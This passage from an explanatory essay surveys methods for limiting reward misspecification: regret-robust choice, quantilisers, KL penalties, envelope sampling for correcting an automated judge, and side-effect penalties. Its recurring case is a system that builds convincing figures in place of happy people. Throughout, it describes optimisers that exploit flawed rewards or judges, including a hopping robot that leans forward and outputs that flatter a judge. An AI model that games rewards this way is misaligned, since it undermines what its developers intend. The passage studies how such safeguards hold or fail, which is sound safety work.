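For choosing a plan, Lazzati and Metelli define the loss as unnormalised regret. In the two-plan case, building people when rule S is right loses 99,900 points, while building figures when rule M is right loses only 100. The method therefore builds figures, and if it can randomise between the plans, it builds them 99.9% of the time. After rescaling, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.999 and 1. "Robust" can therefore mean opposite things, depending on whether a system guards against a low score or a large regret.

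The guarantee also covers only the rewards that the method considers. If Alice also cared about the colour of the balls, and the simulation didn't represent colour, the true difference could lie outside the reported range.

### Sampling from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser, a method that doesn't need a list of rules. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks these actions by their learned score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best 10%.

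Dropping the other actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If each action does some hidden harm that is never below zero, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limits as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It reports that no other strategy with this limit on expected harm does better.

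Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is the plan to build figures, which has the highest learned score, and the other plans' scores follow a normal distribution.

| q | Average score of the other plans it chooses, in standard deviations above the mean | Greatest chance of choosing the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
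| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

A system that maximised the score would choose the figures every time. If that choice means losing 100 happy people, the expected loss at q = 0.01 is at most a hundredth of a person. Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the previous cut. Best-of-n sampling limits the risk in a similar way, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely.

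This protection depends only on how rarely people build figures, so it works even if no candidate rule represents minds. It fails when the harmful action is already part of ordinary behaviour. If 2% of ordinary plans already involve building convincing figures, for example because an entertainment industry makes them, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may build them every time.

Taylor and colleagues consider the base distribution the main difficulty. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to solve the task. For a task nobody has managed, such as finding the first cure for a disease, perhaps one ordinary plan in a billion would succeed. To find that plan reliably, a quantiliser would need such a small q that the limit on its expected harm would give almost no protection.

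The limit also weakens over a series of choices. With q = 0.1, ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. Applying the method once to a whole course of action avoids this multiplication, but the base distribution must then contain whole courses of action that work.

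Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another assumption. He treats the true value of an action as its stated reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. The assumption is that people's ordinary actions do reasonably well on the hidden part on average, and that there is a limit to how good that part can be. Without a limit, very good actions could offset disastrous ones in the average. Suppose the hidden part is +1 for 99% of ordinary actions and −99 for the other 1%. The average is 0, but if the bad actions have the highest stated reward, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 always picks one of them. When the hidden part has no upper limit, plain imitation gives a better guarantee.

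Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep moving. A system that maximised the flawed reward did badly on the true one in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The systems had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the theoretical quantilisers.

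### Penalising departures from familiar behaviour

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a fixed limit. Training maximises

average learned score − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a smaller β means a stronger penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

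A quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, but a high enough score can outweigh this penalty. Suppose the original model proposes the figures once in a million attempts and otherwise creates 100 people. The figures score 99,900 points higher under rule S, so their probability stays below one half only if 1/β is above about 7,230. With a penalty that strong, optimising for the score raises the odds of choosing a plan that creates 100 people over one that creates 50 by only 0.7%. A penalty strong enough to keep the figures unlikely therefore makes the system almost useless for ordinary improvements.

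*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case with much smaller errors. A model gives bad outputs with a small probability ε, and an automated judge rates them γ points above good ones. If ε is 0.1% and γ is 1, the judge looks accurate on the model's ordinary outputs. But after training with β = 10, about 96% of the model's outputs are bad, despite the penalty.

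They propose using a limited number of expert labels on the outputs that optimisation might favour. Their method, envelope sampling, mainly samples what the model would produce after training on the current judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge before the final training. If the example has 100 different bad outputs, about 1,500 such labels are enough to find them all with 95% probability. With 70,000 labels on ordinary outputs, the judge would very probably still have enough errors for bad outputs to dominate. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the exploitation of its errors, but using ordinary samples did not. The theory assumes that the judge is within a known distance of the truth, which developers usually can't check. The experts must also be able to recognise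 bad outputs.

How well a penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, whose probability falls off quickly with size, with heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls off slowly. When errors are light-tailed, the best policy's true value keeps rising as the penalty is relaxed, but when they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned score while being no better than the original model.

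For example, if the system raises their probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, so a penalty on divergence barely increases. The average learned score roughly doubles, from 100 to 200, while the true value falls by 0.1%. Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about those models, but warn that future sources of reward may differ.

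The penalty also has to measure distance from behaviour the developer trusts, but a developer who trusts a person may have only a model that imitates that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that staying close to such an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. The paper's imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which has to give some probability to any action its data doesn't rule out. Suppose the person would never build figures, but the imitator gives the plan a probability of one in a million. A system can then build figures at a finite penalty, even though its divergence from the person is infinite. Training the imitator on more data reduces this problem, but extremely slowly.

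### Penalising side effects and odd examples

Another kind of penalty applies to changes in the world. In one proposal that Taylor and colleagues discuss, the system compares a few important features of the world under its plan with the same features if it did nothing, and is penalised for the difference. But good results have consequences too. Someone who gets a new house may live there for years and find a better job, so a system could lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the owner out. In the two-plan case, 100 happy people would go on to change the world in many ways, while 100,000 figures could just stand in a warehouse. A penalty on side effects may therefore favour the figures.

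Taylor and colleagues also consider restricting a system to typical examples of what it has learned. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers should make an average one rather than a tiny, cheaper one that still counts as a screwdriver. If the restriction is too strict, the system accepts only exact copies of its examples and can make nothing. A moderate version would rule out crowds of two-millimetre figures, since no happy person in the training data was that small. It would still allow a life-sized figure if the system judges what is typical by outward features, because the figure has the outward features of a typical happy person.
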